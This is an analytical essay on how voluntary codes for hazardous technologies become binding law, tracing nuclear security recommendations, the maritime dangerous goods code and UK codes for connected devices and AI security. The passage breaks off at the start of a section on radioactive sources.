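# Do voluntary good practice compendia become binding rules for dangerous technologies?

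## What good practice compendia are and how they can become binding

A good practice compendium is a document that collects recommended measures for controlling a hazard and has no legal force of its own. Governments, international agencies and industry associations write them under names such as code of conduct, guidelines, recommendations and framework. Compendia exist for nuclear material, toxic chemicals, dangerous cargo, laboratory pathogens and computer networks, and the safety frameworks of AI companies are also compendia of this kind. Some compendia have become requirements that a regulator can enforce, while others are still only advice decades later.

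The same good practice text can be advice in one country and law in another, depending on whether national regulations refer to it. For example, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for the peaceful use of nuclear energy, publishes recommendations on guarding nuclear material and plants against theft and sabotage. Specialists call them by their document number, INFCIRC/225. The current edition, *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), offers national regulators "recommended requirements". Lackner (2025) explains in *Recommendations for the ongoing revision of IAEA NSS No 13* that the recommendations do not bind the agency's members, but some national regulations and numerous agreements between governments refer to them.

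### Soft law and binding rules

Soft law consists of written norms that states or firms accept without legal obligation. A binding rule, or hard law, is a duty whose breach has a legal consequence, such as a fine, a lost licence or a claim for damages. Treaties, statutes, regulations, licences and contracts can create binding rules. Hardening is the process by which the content of a voluntary document becomes binding.

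Fukui, in *International Nuclear Security Law*, reviews more than half a dozen definitions of soft law and finds none that all scholars accept. One reason is that some writers also apply the term to treaties so vague that they oblige their parties to do almost nothing.

The most widely used way of sorting this out comes from the political scientists Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal. With three co-authors they set out three dimensions along which a rule can be more or less law-like. For Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, obligation means that a rule legally binds states or other actors, so that others can judge their behaviour by the procedures and arguments of law. Precision means that the rule defines without ambiguity what conduct it requires, permits or forbids. Delegation means that third parties, such as courts or agencies, have authority to interpret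 and apply the rule, to settle disputes over it and perhaps to make further rules. A statute that caps emissions of a pollutant scores high on all three. The dimensions are matters of degree and can vary independently, though Abbott and colleagues also give a simplified version in which each is either high or low. Some of their examples:

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
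| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act (1975); technical standards | Low | High | Low |
| Spheres of influence | Low | Low | Low |

Most good practice compendia belong in the same category as the Helsinki Final Act, the Cold War accord on European security, which is fairly detailed but not legally binding. Its signatories ruled out registering it with the United Nations as a treaty, to signal that international law did not govern it. Agenda 21, the environmental programme of the 1992 Rio conference, is also detailed but not binding. Abbott and colleagues presume that supporters of such texts want precision because it gives the texts more political weight.

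Some of the detail in a voluntary text may also be there because the text is voluntary. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) lists among the claimed advantages of soft law that states can be more ambitious when they do not have to worry about enforcement. If that is right, the people who wrote a voluntary text may resist making the same words compulsory. But precision also makes hardening easier, since a regulator can copy a precise paragraph almost as it stands. A precise rule is not necessarily a strict one, though. Abbott and colleagues point out that "drive slowly" may produce slower driving than a limit of 55 miles per hour if drivers normally do 50.

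Abbott and Snidal's definition, which Shaffer and Pollack adopt, counts an arrangement as soft law once it is weakened on any of the three dimensions. The Vienna Convention on the ozone layer is therefore soft law, although it is a treaty. Many lawyers prefer to divide texts into binding and non-binding. Shaffer and Pollack attribute the disagreement mostly to vantage point. A judge deciding a dispute has to treat a text as binding or not, whereas a negotiator can choose among many gradations between hard and soft law. The judge's division is the useful one for deciding whether a recommendation has become law. Precision and delegation help to explain why that step was easy or hard, and how much it changed.

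### Five routes to legal force

A voluntary document can acquire legal force in five main ways.

1. **Treaty.** States write the document's content into a treaty, or promise in a treaty to apply it.
2. **National regulation.** A legislature or regulator copies the content into domestic law or incorporates it by reference, which means that the law names the document instead of repeating it.
3. **Licence, contract or grant.** Whoever controls a permit, a supply or a sum of money makes compliance a condition of getting it.
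4. **Court.** A judge treats the document as the standard of care that a reasonable operator would have met, or treats a public promise to follow it as a representation that must be true.
5. **Sanctioning body.** An institution that already has power to impose penalties enforces the content without anyone negotiating a treaty.

The African nuclear-weapon-free zone treaty, which African states signed in 1996, gives some treaty force to advisory documents. Fukui notes that Article 10 commits each party to apply physical protection "equivalent to" that in the main nuclear security convention and in the IAEA's recommendations and guidelines, but the word "equivalent" leaves a government room to argue about what it must do. Agreements between two governments can also make guidance binding. According to *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*,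 some bilateral safeguards agreements prescribe INFCIRC/225 as the standard for the nuclear material that one country supplies to the other.

Japan has often used national regulation to make such codes binding. Fukui describes how it incorporated the international code on dangerous goods at sea into its ship safety law and the rules on shipping and storing such goods. A Japanese shipping company that departs from the code then answers to a Japanese authority, whatever the code's status elsewhere.

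When a law or agreement incorporates a voluntary text by reference, it matters a good deal which versions the reference covers. Lackner reports that some agreements citing INFCIRC/225 cover all its future revisions, while many others name a particular revision or rely only on its principles. Covering all future revisions gives power to the people who revise the voluntary text, because each change alters the legal duties of parties who may have had no say in it. If the reference is to one edition, the legislature or the treaty's parties keep that power, but the rule stays fixed until they update it. Lackner expects more ambitious revisions to take longer to affect such laws, possibly so long that the next revision is already due.

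Licences, contracts and grants can make good practice binding by requiring it in exchange for something the recipient wants. Lackner mentions, for example, that INFCIRC/225 appears in Project Supply Agreements, under which the IAEA helps a country obtain nuclear equipment or fuel. A government that wants the supply accepts the condition. However, the duty binds only those who signed, and a firm or country that can get the same thing elsewhere can avoid it.

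A voluntary code can gain legal force through the courts without a decision by a legislature. In a negligence case, the judge or jury has to decide what reasonable care would have looked like, and a widely accepted industry document is obvious evidence. Under the law on deception, a company that tells customers or investors that it follows a code, but does not, may have made a false statement. The claim against it rests on that statement rather than the code, so companies have an incentive to promise little or to word their promises loosely. Shaffer and Pollack observe that a non-binding instrument can also affect how a judge reads the terms of a binding one.

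The nearest example of a sanctioning body is the United Nations Security Council. Khripunov's *International Legal Framework for Strengthening Nuclear Security* describes Resolution 1540 of 2004, in which the Council ordered every member state to set up domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to terrorists and other non-state groups. Some governments objected that the Council was imposing duties outside the ordinary process of negotiation. The experts who review compliance fill in a grid of about 390 fields for each country, using the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a voluntary club of exporting states, as informal guidance. This is a fairly weak form of enforcement. The guidelines are still not binding, but a state's record of compliance with the binding resolution now depends partly on them.

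### National implementation and the hard or soft label

Khripunov concludes from the nuclear case that, more broadly, whether an instrument is legally binding matters less than how states implement it at home. If a government ratifies a treaty but never carries its provisions into domestic law, nobody inside the country has to behave differently. A government that writes a recommendation into its regulations and applies them rigorously achieves an effect similar to a treaty's.

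The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, for example, extended the convention to nuclear facilities and to material in domestic use, storage and transport. But it sets out general measures and leaves the specific requirements to domestic bodies, some of which, Khripunov writes, lack the legal and technical resources to set them. The amendment also did not enter into force until May 2016. A regulator that had adopted the IAEA's recommendations in the meantime would have had rules in place years earlier.

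The argument is strongest for plant operators, shippers or laboratories under one government's authority, and weaker for duties that states owe each other. Abbott and colleagues note that a state can bring legal claims and seek legal remedies against another under a binding agreement but not under a non-binding one, whatever their domestic laws say. A government can also repeal its own regulation without other states' consent. And "written into national law" can mean many things. Many regulators told people in Lackner's field that they follow the spirit of INFCIRC/225 but not its exact wording, which is especially common in advanced nuclear states that set performance goals for operators instead of prescribing measures. Judging whether such a country has made the recommendations binding requires looking at its actual regulations, and a yes or no answer will often be too crude.

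### Uptake, incorporation, conduct and capture

People who call a voluntary document a success may mean quite different things by it. Four tests keep them apart.

**Uptake** is how many states or firms say they follow a document. The evidence is signatures, letters of commitment and company announcements, which are easy to count. According to Khripunov, 119 states had made a political commitment to the IAEA's code of conduct on radioactive sources by late 2013. But sending a letter takes little effort, and a state whose practice already matched the code can sign as easily as one that would have to change everything.

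**Incorporation** means writing a document's content into national law. The evidence is a statute, regulation or binding licence condition that reproduces the document's measures or names their source. In its proposal for revising INFCIRC/225, the IAEA (2024) wrote that numerous binding international instruments cite the document and that it serves as a reference for national legislation. That is a good reason to look for incorporation, but the clause itself, with its date and the edition it names, is stronger proof. Treaty clauses and private contracts also show hardening, but they should be counted separately because they bind different people.

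**Conduct** is what states or firms do in practice, as distinct from what they have signed. Evidence of it includes inspection findings, audits, incident records and measurements from before and after adoption. Outsiders often have trouble getting this evidence, especially in security, where operators have reasons to keep quiet. A survey of national practice in 2023 by Hiroshima for Peace found that every country it covered had taken some action to apply INFCIRC/225, except North Korea, for which it had no information. The extent varied by country, and governments had published less about it since 2016. Peer review, in which experts from other countries examine a state's practice, usually by invitation, provides more direct evidence. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) counts more than 100 such missions under the IAEA's advisory service since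 1996. That count shows that states admitted reviewers, but not what the reviewers found or whether anyone acted on it.

Even good evidence that behaviour matches a rule doesn't show that the rule caused it. Shaffer and Pollack adopt a distinction between compliance, where behaviour matches a rule, and effectiveness, where the rule led to the behaviour. According to NTI, Belgium expanded surveillance and required workers to act in pairs or threes in more situations after an insider sabotaged the Doel-4 nuclear plant in 2014. These changes brought Belgian practice closer to what security guidance recommends, but the sabotage is a more obvious explanation for them than the guidance.

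**Capture** occurs when those a rule governs shape it to serve their interests over the public's. Evidence would include who drafted the rule, who paid for the drafting, which proposals were dropped between versions, and whether the final text follows the position of the regulated over that of independent experts. Participation alone is not enough evidence, since the people who run a plant usually know most about it. Capture can be hard to judge, as INFCIRC/225 illustrates. Lackner notes that every member state has to agree to changes, so the governments that the recommendations address can block them. The 2011 edition has no explicit guidance on reducing the use of highly enriched uranium, a material usable in weapons, although more than 20 countries later pledged not to use it in new civilian facilities. Only the negotiating record could show whether somebody kept such guidance out or the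 drafters regarded it as a separate subject.

### The selection problem

It is hard to estimate from past codes how often they become law, because those that did are recorded in statutes, court cases and official histories, while a code that a dozen firms signed and everybody forgot leaves few records and gets little attention from scholars. A researcher who found ten codes that became law could not tell from their histories whether governments and industries had adopted twelve codes in all, which would make the rate 83 per cent, or 400, which would make it 2.5 per cent.

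International regimes do not naturally become more legalised over time, either. The ozone regime went from a vague convention in 1985 to a precise protocol two years later, but Abbott and colleagues also cite the whaling regime, whose level of legalisation appears to have stayed about the same, and the move from fixed to floating exchange rates, where it seems to have declined. They take no position on whether legalisation is increasing overall.

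A single case can also be hard to classify, because the result may depend on whether one counts treaties or national statutes. Khripunov read the 119 commitments to the radioactive sources code as a sign of wide support for starting to upgrade it to hard law, and a 2013 conference in Abu Dhabi recommended a working group to consider the idea. The code is still non-binding internationally, but the United States had already put its central provisions into a statute in 2005.

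A subtler bias comes from which documents become binding. Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft and hard law tend to build on each other where powerful states agree, and that states more often use one against the other where they disagree about who gains. If so, the famous successes come disproportionately from fields where powerful states already agreed, and the voluntary texts may deserve less credit than they get. The proper way to correct for this would be to list every code when it is adopted and track what happens to all of them, including the unremarkable ones. Without that, individual histories can show that a voluntary code can become binding and what conditions were present when one did, but not how likely the next one is to do so.

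### Three views of voluntary documents

There are three competing views of these documents. The first is that law grows out of voluntary practice, and that non-binding agreements are what Khripunov calls testing grounds for ideas before states codify them. The second is that rules between states work best when they stay voluntary, because governments will agree sooner, and to more, if no legal claim can follow. The third and most sceptical is that industry codes delay law and serve their authors, who offer a weak code to convince legislators that a strong statute is unnecessary.

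## The view that law grows out of voluntary practice

On this view, a compendium is an early stage of a law. Governments that would refuse a treaty will often accept a recommendation, because they can ignore the parts they dislike. Their regulators then use the text, and later editions correct what proved unworkable. After some years, many governments already do much of what a treaty would require, so ratifying one would change little for them. Herbach (2014), in *The Nuclear Security Implementation Initiative*, applied this reasoning to states that had not joined the nuclear security treaties, arguing that putting the IAEA's guidelines into effect at home would make it easier for them to join later.

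If law grows out of voluntary practice, provisions that began as advice should later appear in binding texts. This is easy to check, and it has happened in nuclear security, dangerous cargo and connected devices. It is much harder to show that the voluntary period helped, either by making the binding rule come sooner or turn out better than it otherwise would have, or by changing how the people guarding the hazard behaved.

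### Nuclear material: from the 1972 recommendations to the Convention

The IAEA wrote recommendations on guarding nuclear material because it could do little else. *Physically protecting nuclear materials in transport*, a 1985 article by Ha-Vinh Phuong of the agency's legal division, explains that the IAEA's statute made it responsible for protecting only the material in its own custody. States had not used that custody arrangement as the statute foresaw. Each government was responsible for security everywhere else. But weak security in one country could endanger its neighbours, particularly when material crossed borders, so governments wanted a common standard.

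According to the IAEA, its staff and a group of government consultants began work in 1971 on guidelines they intended to be flexible and open to review from time to time. The history by Matter (2010), a specialist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, starts with the "gray book" of 1972. The IAEA issued an expanded version as INFCIRC/225 in 1975, and Lackner counts five revisions since, the first in 1977 and the latest in 2011.

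The document centers on a table that sorts nuclear material into categories by type and quantity. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium, or five kilograms of uranium-235 in fresh highly enriched uranium, falls in Category I, which has the tightest protection. The rest of the text sets out measures for the categories. For shipments, according to Ha-Vinh Phuong, these included keeping transit times short, transferring the material as few times as possible, avoiding regular schedules and checking in advance that everyone involved was trustworthy.

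The recommendations also mentioned that a convention on cooperation between states would be desirable, which is some evidence against the view that governments issue voluntary texts to avoid treaties. A review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty took up the idea in May 1975, and 58 states and the European Atomic Energy Community then negotiated the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. They adopted it in October 1979 and opened it for signature in 1980. Its annexes, which set out categories of nuclear material and the level of protection for each, reflect the 1977 edition of INFCIRC/225. Mangan and Kessler, of Sandia and the US State Department, describe that edition as the basis for the Convention's levels of protection.

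But the negotiators adopted only part of INFCIRC/225, which covered material in use, in storage and in transit within a country. The Convention's duties to protect material applied mainly to international transport. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a 2010 paper by three Australian nuclear regulators, describes the Convention as mostly covering what to protect and report, with little on how to protect it. Even this limited treaty was slow to become binding. It needed 21 ratifications, had 10 by January 1985, and entered into force in 1987.

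### The 2005 Amendment

The next move of content from the recommendations into the treaty is easier to trace, because the negotiators worked from a list. In 1999 the IAEA published a fourth revision of INFCIRC/225, with a new chapter on sabotage and the concept of a design basis threat, a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. Around the same time, Australia and some other parties to the Convention began pressing for a review of the treaty. An expert group reported in May 2001 that there was "a clear need to strengthen the international physical protection regime". It compiled twelve fundamental principles from the 1999 recommendations, and the IAEA's board adopted them that September. States began drafting an amendment in December 2001 and in 2005 agreed on a text that included the twelve principles.

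| Content of the recommendations | Form it took in the treaty |
|---|---|
| Categories of material by type and quantity | Annex to the 1980 Convention |
| Protection levels for international shipments | Annex to the 1980 Convention |
| Security of material in domestic use, storage and transport | General duty in the 2005 Amendment |
| Protection of facilities against sabotage | General duty in the 2005 Amendment |
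| Security based on a current evaluation of the threat | Fundamental principle in the 2005 Amendment |
| Detailed advice on fences, alarms, guards and exercises with mock attackers | None |
| Detailed advice on insiders and cyber attacks | None |

The principles are loosely binding. Parties have to apply them "insofar as is reasonable and practicable", which leaves a government plenty of discretion.

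*Towards a Stronger Global Legal Framework for Nuclear Security*, Herbach's article for the IAEA's own magazine, places the Amendment within the broader push against terrorism that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. But the expert group had called for an amendment four months before the attacks. Most plausibly, the recommendations supplied the wording, while much of the political will came from the attacks. Negotiations can move faster when they start from agreed text, so the recommendations still made a real contribution, but a smaller one than the simple form of the view suggests.

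Political will was lacking again after the negotiations. The Amendment needed ratification by two thirds of the Convention's parties, but only 36 of the 143 had joined by May 2010. It entered into force in May 2016. Herbach counts 136 parties to the Amendment by April 2024, with 28 parties to the Convention still outside it and another 33 countries in neither. Liberia and Mongolia have joined since then, according to the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025).

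### How the recommendations became binding without the treaty

Countries that sell nuclear material began requiring buyers to apply INFCIRC/225 before the Amendment. Australia, a large uranium exporter, requires this in every supply agreement for all the material covered, and the United States and Canada have similar clauses. These clauses cover material in a buyer's own stores and reactors, which the original Convention hardly did. Mangan and Kessler report that national regulations and supply agreements had already adopted the 1977 edition.

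The American export rule, reproduced in eCFR's *Physical security standards* (2010), shows how this works in practice. A country that receives US nuclear material must protect it at a level "at least comparable to" the recommendations in the current (2011) edition of INFCIRC/225, which the rule incorporates by reference. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American licensing authority, judges this from the foreign government's written assurances, country visits, exchanges of information and other sources. The rule dates from July 2010, and regulators have amended it once, in July 2014. They therefore probably took more than three years to add the reference to the 2011 edition, which the IAEA did not change in the meantime.

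A recommendation with legal force is also harder to rewrite. When experts drafted the 2011 edition, the IAEA was reorganising its guidance into layers, with principles at the top and technical detail further down. INFCIRC/225 should have lost much of its detail under that scheme, but the drafters kept it because the supply agreements needed something specific enough to hold a buyer to. The Australian regulators worried about a later edition dropping the detail. Suppliers could then cite more detailed guides, but those might be too prescriptive for a treaty, and amending dozens of agreements would be slow. The text's legal uses had begun to limit how its drafters could revise it, a side effect that advocates of this route seldom mention.

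Brazil is a good example of national rules coming before the treaty. Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2023* (2023) records that when Brazil ratified the Amendment in 2022, its government stated that the key principles and obligations were already in its domestic regulations. This is what the view predicts. It also means that the treaty may have changed very little in Brazil, since the useful changes had come earlier.

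### Summit pledges and the revision now under way

Between 2010 and 2016, more than 50 world leaders met at four Nuclear Security Summits, which President Obama had initiated. Groups of governments made joint pledges there that went further than the full group would accept, and the IAEA later published several of them under its own document numbers. The pledges supplemented the voluntary guidance in INFCIRC/225 with further voluntary commitments.

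INFCIRC/869 is the broadest. At the 2014 summit, 35 states promised to "meet the intent" of the IAEA's recommendations, to host peer reviews periodically and act on the results, and to ensure that people responsible for security were "demonstrably competent". Herbach thought the promise on peer review fairly clear, since anyone can see whether a country has invited reviewers. He was less happy with "meet the intent". Nobody monitors the pledge, so a government could declare its existing system good enough and change nothing. China, India, Pakistan and Russia were not among the 35, but the pledge did include eight states that had not yet joined the 2005 Amendment.

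INFCIRC/908 commits governments to run programmes against theft or sabotage by people who work at a site. Bunn, Holgate and colleagues counted 27 supporting countries in *IAEA Nuclear Security Recommendations (INFCIRC/225)*, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington research group, now counts more than 30. INFCIRC/912 is a pledge to keep highly enriched uranium out of new civilian facilities and, as soon as feasible, to convert or close existing reactors that run on it. Nigeria and Poland have since got rid of all their stocks, which is a real change in conduct. It is less clear how much the pledge contributed, because the United States was already running a programme to remove such material from vulnerable sites abroad.

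The summits also seem to have helped the treaty. The Foreign Service Journal (2026) reports that the number of adherents more than tripled during the summit period. A government preparing an announcement for fifty heads of state has a reason to get an overdue ratification through its parliament. The momentum faded after the summits ended. NTI's *Revitalize Nuclear Security Confidence Building* (2023) found that, among countries with nuclear facilities, only Slovenia and Switzerland had made new political commitments to international best practice since 2020, both by joining the insider pledge.

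None of these pledges has become treaty law, but some of their content may be added to INFCIRC/225. In 2024, IAEA member states decided to revise the 2011 edition along with the three other documents at the top of the agency's security guidance. Technical experts held two meetings on the revision in April and May 2025. Participants from 49 countries attended a session of the supervising committee that year, according to the World Nuclear Transport Institute (WNTI 2025). NTI wants the new edition to recommend insider-threat programmes like those in INFCIRC/908. Bunn and colleagues argued that it should also recommend regular peer review, which the 2011 edition does not.

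If they succeed, a promise that about 30 governments made voluntarily will become a recommendation to all IAEA members, and a duty under any supply agreement that covers future editions. It would be the clearest example yet of what this view describes. But the revision may not go that far. Lackner notes that the approved plan calls for fairly modest changes and repeatedly describes them as limited. She also favours restraint. The treaty looks even less likely to change. At the first review conference, in 2022, China, Russia and the United States all called the amended Convention adequate, and Russia added that it needed no new amendments. The next conference is in April 2027.

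### Protection or paperwork

The recommendations became law in several ways over a long time, but the evidence on whether this has made uranium safer is patchy.

Many parties have not even met the Convention's requirement to inform the IAEA of the laws that give effect to it. By the end of 2021, 64 countries had done so, and NTI's *Strengthen Legal Frameworks to Support Nuclear Security Globally* (2023) put the figure at 73 of the Amendment's 131 parties, about twice as many as at the end of 2019. That is quick progress, but the other 58 parties had still not shown that they were carrying out the treaty. The Convention's text, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reproduces, lets a government withhold information that would jeopardise its security, but this explains only some of the missing reports, because most countries publish their statutes anyway.

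Peer review examines physical security more directly. The IAEA's teams compare a host country's laws, and its practice at particular sites, with the agency's guidance. They had carried out 85 missions by the end of 2019, and more than half of all missions to date have come since the 2011 edition appeared. No country hosted a mission in 2020, because of the pandemic, and only Finland did in 2022, but the IAEA completed five in the year to June 2025, close to the old peak of six a year. Outsiders learn little from these missions. When Bunn and colleagues checked, only Australia, Canada, Japan, Norway and Sweden had published all or part of the results of recent ones. Only a third of the countries with nuclear material or facilities had asked for a mission in the previous five years, and a country that invites inspectors is probably more confident in its security than one that doesn't.

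The best public evidence on conduct comes from US inspections of American nuclear exports. *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), an audit by the US Congress's Government Accountability Office, reviewed the records of 55 visits that US teams made to foreign sites between 1994 and 2010. The sites met the IAEA's guidelines on 27 visits and failed to meet them on 21. For the other seven, the team could not make an assessment or the documents were missing. Excluding those seven, the sites fell short on 44 per cent of visits. With a few old exceptions, the host governments had promised in a binding agreement to maintain adequate security.

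The sample behind that number could easily look worse than the average, because the teams gave priority to sites with large amounts of weapons-usable material and treated previous failures as a reason to return. GAO also combines 17 years of results, so we can't tell whether sites were improving. Still, the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that putting a recommendation into an agreement is enough.

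Individual cases in the audit are more encouraging. At one site, the US team recommended perimeter fences, sensors, cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO staff later saw a new fence going up around the building with the most sensitive material, an armed guard outside it and motion detectors around the wider complex. At another site, the supervisor objected that security was a matter of national sovereignty and that the guidelines were open to interpretation. American officials had most success when a country had applied for more uranium and they could use the pending licence to get a visit. They had no right to demand one, and GAO found no specific right to verify security in any of the 27 cooperation agreements then in force. In 2015 GAO identified 11 key sites, holding more than 3,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium, that US teams had not visited in more than 20 years.

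Theft counts are not good enough to settle the matter. According to the American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), states reported 236 incidents to the IAEA's trafficking database in 2025, up from 147 the year before, and the IAEA attributed the increase to late reporting of older cases. Only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything. The database also covers all kinds of radioactive material, much of it unrelated to INFCIRC/225.

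A lack of thefts doesn't prove much either. US energy officials told GAO that nobody had stolen American nuclear material from a foreign facility since the 1970s, when two fuel rods of low-enriched uranium disappeared, and called this the best measure of success. But inspectors judged the facility that lost the rods to be well below the IAEA's guidelines as late as 1990, so it had presumably avoided further thefts for more than a decade by luck.

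The civilian record also leaves out most of the world's nuclear material, which is in military programmes. Herbach points out that no international security standards apply there. The United States had led the work on the 2011 recommendations, but in 2012 an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into the Y-12 site in Tennessee, which stores highly enriched uranium for the American weapons programme.

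Protection improved at particular sites, mostly where outsiders inspected them and had something to offer or withhold. It has probably improved generally since the 1970s, since so many countries now have rules and regulators, but nobody has published the before-and-after measurements needed to establish this.

### Dangerous goods at sea

The transport of dangerous goods supports this view more clearly. In the early 1950s a drum of solvent could need one label on a train, another on a ship and a third when it was unloaded abroad. In 1953 the United Nations Economic and Social Council asked for a committee of experts to address this, and the committee produced its first recommendations in 1956. The recommendations group hazardous substances into classes, give each substance a number and set out how to package, mark and document it. Petrol, for example, is UN 1203 in Class 3, flammable liquids,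 everywhere.

In 1960 a conference on SOLAS, the main treaty for safety at sea, recommended that governments adopt a uniform international code for carrying dangerous goods by ship. SOLAS already contained some general duties on packing and marking these goods, so the code could supply the detail. The United Nations' maritime agency, now called the International Maritime Organization (IMO), adopted the International Maritime Dangerous Goods (IMDG) Code as a recommendation in 1965. Over the following decades, shipping nations including Japan wrote it into their own laws. In 2002 the IMO amended SOLAS to make the Code mandatory from 1 January 2004.

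By then the change in legal status was mostly a formality. A shipper who ignored the Code risked having the cargo refused at the next port, so following it made commercial sense even where no law required it. Everyone also gains from using the same labels, just as everyone gains from driving on the same side of the road. These incentives are much weaker in nuclear security. A government that spends more on guards doesn't get easier access to foreign markets unless a supplier makes guards a condition of sale.

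The IMO also avoided the long wait for ratifications that delayed the nuclear Amendment. It revises the Code every two years, and under SOLAS the changes take effect on a set date unless enough governments object. The UN recommendations remain voluntary. Since 1996 the committee has drafted them as model regulations that legislators can copy, and the rules for air transport and European roads also draw on them. A compendium can evidently stay advisory indefinitely even when most of its content is law nearly everywhere.

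Making the IMDG Code mandatory hasn't stopped shippers from breaking it. Some still declare dangerous cargo as harmless to save money or trouble, which sometimes causes fires on container ships. But inspectors can open a container in any port where a ship calls, so the Code has a form of outside checking that the nuclear recommendations have never had.

### Connected devices

In 2016, malicious software called Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, largely by trying manufacturers' default passwords. Its operators used the devices to knock major websites offline. In October 2018, the British government published a voluntary code of practice for makers of consumer devices that connect to the internet. The code has 13 guidelines, which range from encrypting communications to making it easy for owners to delete their data. The government listed the three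 most urgent first: no default passwords, a public contact point for people who find security flaws, and regular software updates.

HP and the smart-home company Centrica Hive signed up to the code at its launch, but other companies were slow to follow. By May 2019 the government had concluded that encouragement was not working well enough and opened a consultation on legislation. ETSI, a European standards body, had turned the code into a technical specification in February 2019, and it published a full European standard in June 2020. Parliament passed the Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act in December 2022, and its security duties took effect on 29 April 2024. Companies that break them face fines of up to £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

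The law covers only the three priority guidelines, and it weakens one of them considerably. A manufacturer must give each device a unique password or let the owner set one, and it must publish a contact point for reporting flaws. The code also advised manufacturers to provide updates, but the law requires them only to state the minimum period for which they will do so, and a company can comply by announcing a short one. The other ten guidelines are still advice in Britain. Under the regulations, a product that meets certain provisions of the ETSI standard counts as meeting the legal duties.

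This history only partly fits the view. The code gave legislators a text, and ETSI gave them a technical version that manufacturers elsewhere could also use. But legislators acted because good practice had failed to spread through the industry, not to confirm practice that was already common. The voluntary code served as a first draft of the law and as a test of whether a law was necessary, and it may have been more useful as a test.

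### The British code for AI security

The British government has since tried to repeat the sequence deliberately. On 31 January 2025 it published a voluntary code of practice for the cyber security of AI and announced that it would take the text to ETSI as the basis for a global standard. The code's 13 principles cover the life of an AI system from design to disposal. Under the code, developers should, among other things, assess threats to a system, keep track of their data and models, secure their supply chains, test before release and monitor the system's behaviour in use. The dangers it covers include data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. The code is about protecting AI systems from attackers, a much narrower subject than AI safety.

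ETSI published a technical specification based on the AI code within a few months, in spring 2025, and a European standard around the turn of the year. The AI code is now roughly where the device code was in mid-2020. The device code got its force from an Act that made particular duties law and a regulator to enforce them, which the AI code still lacks.

The last step may be harder this time. An inspector can buy a camera, plug it in and see whether the password is unique. To decide whether a developer has properly evaluated the threats to a model, the inspector would have to use judgement and would need access to the developer's records and probably its staff. If legislators choose as they did with devices, they will start with the principles that are easiest to check, which may not be the ones that matter most.

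### Whether only the easy parts become law

A sceptic could accept all of these histories and still argue that, in each case, the parts that became binding were those hardly anyone opposed. The nuclear treaty included a table of quantities and a list of general principles but left out the guards and fences, which cost money. Britain chose three of the 13 guidelines and weakened the expensive one. If the voluntary stage leads only to rules that governments and companies would have accepted anyway, it deserves little of the credit, and the difficult measures may stay voluntary indefinitely.

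The device code is some evidence against the sceptic's view. In 2018, well before it decided to legislate, the government put default passwords at the top of its list because they mattered most. The Mirai botnet had shown what they could lead to, and many manufacturers were still using them. A rule can be cheap and uncontroversial and still change what companies do, which some ambitious treaties have failed to do.

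The duties that governments contest also change over time. In 1979 governments would accept few duties to protect nuclear material inside their own borders. In 2005 they agreed to a general duty to do so, after 25 years in which the recommendations had covered domestic sites and many regulators had got used to applying them. On a smaller scale, the IMDG Code's chapter on training shore-based staff remained advisory when the Code became mandatory in 2004, but the IMO made that training compulsory in 2010. The sceptic's argument about nuclear detail holds only for the treaty. Supply agreements and national regulations made fences and guards binding, since a supplier or regulator could insist on them without persuading a hundred other governments.

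This answers a good part of the objection, but some nuclear measures have stayed voluntary. Governments have gradually accepted more duties to protect nuclear material but have resisted letting anyone else verify that they meet them. More than fifty years after the first recommendations, no treaty requires a government to let foreign experts examine how it guards its material. The American agreements require the buyer to maintain adequate security but, as of GAO's audit, gave the seller no specific right to check.

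## The view that rules between states work best when left voluntary

On this view, a voluntary text doesn't need to become a treaty, and trying to turn it into one may drive away some of its supporters. Khripunov supplies much of the argument for keeping texts voluntary, though he would like some to become binding eventually. Governments can agree on a voluntary text without a slow formal negotiation, more of them will join, and each can then make the content binding at home through its own regulations. Shaffer and Pollack's list of soft law's claimed advantages also includes greater ambition.

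Khripunov illustrates the point about participation with the Proliferation Security Initiative, in which about 70 states cooperate to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts. The members mostly train together and share a limited amount of information, and Khripunov thinks this is why so many states have joined. Some other governments help with particular interceptions, even in their own waters, but won't join because they fear that taking part in all of them would have consequences at home and abroad. A treaty would presumably put off more governments like these.

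A more modest version of the argument is that a voluntary text is the best anyone can get. *The Need for an International Law-Informed Code of Conduct* proposes a code for the systems that governments use to control their nuclear weapons, because states have become reluctant to make formal law about armed conflict and security and a treaty seems remote. This argument is reasonable, but it supports voluntary rules only where no treaty is available. A good test of whether voluntary rules work better than treaties would compare a voluntary text with a treaty on a similar subject from about the same time. Nuclear security has such a pair, the code of conduct for radioactive sources that the IAEA approved in 2003 and the Amendment to the nuclear material convention that governments agreed on in 2005.

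### Radioactive sources

A radioactive source is a small, usually sealed piece of radioactive material. Hospitals use sources to treat cancer, and factories use them to X-ray welds. The strongest can kill an unprotected person in under an hour. Sources can't cause a nuclear explosion, but a terrorist could scatter their contents with ordinary explosives. In 1987 scavengers in the Brazilian city of Goiânia broke open an abandoned radiotherapy source. Four people died, and the clean-up alone cost more than $20 million.

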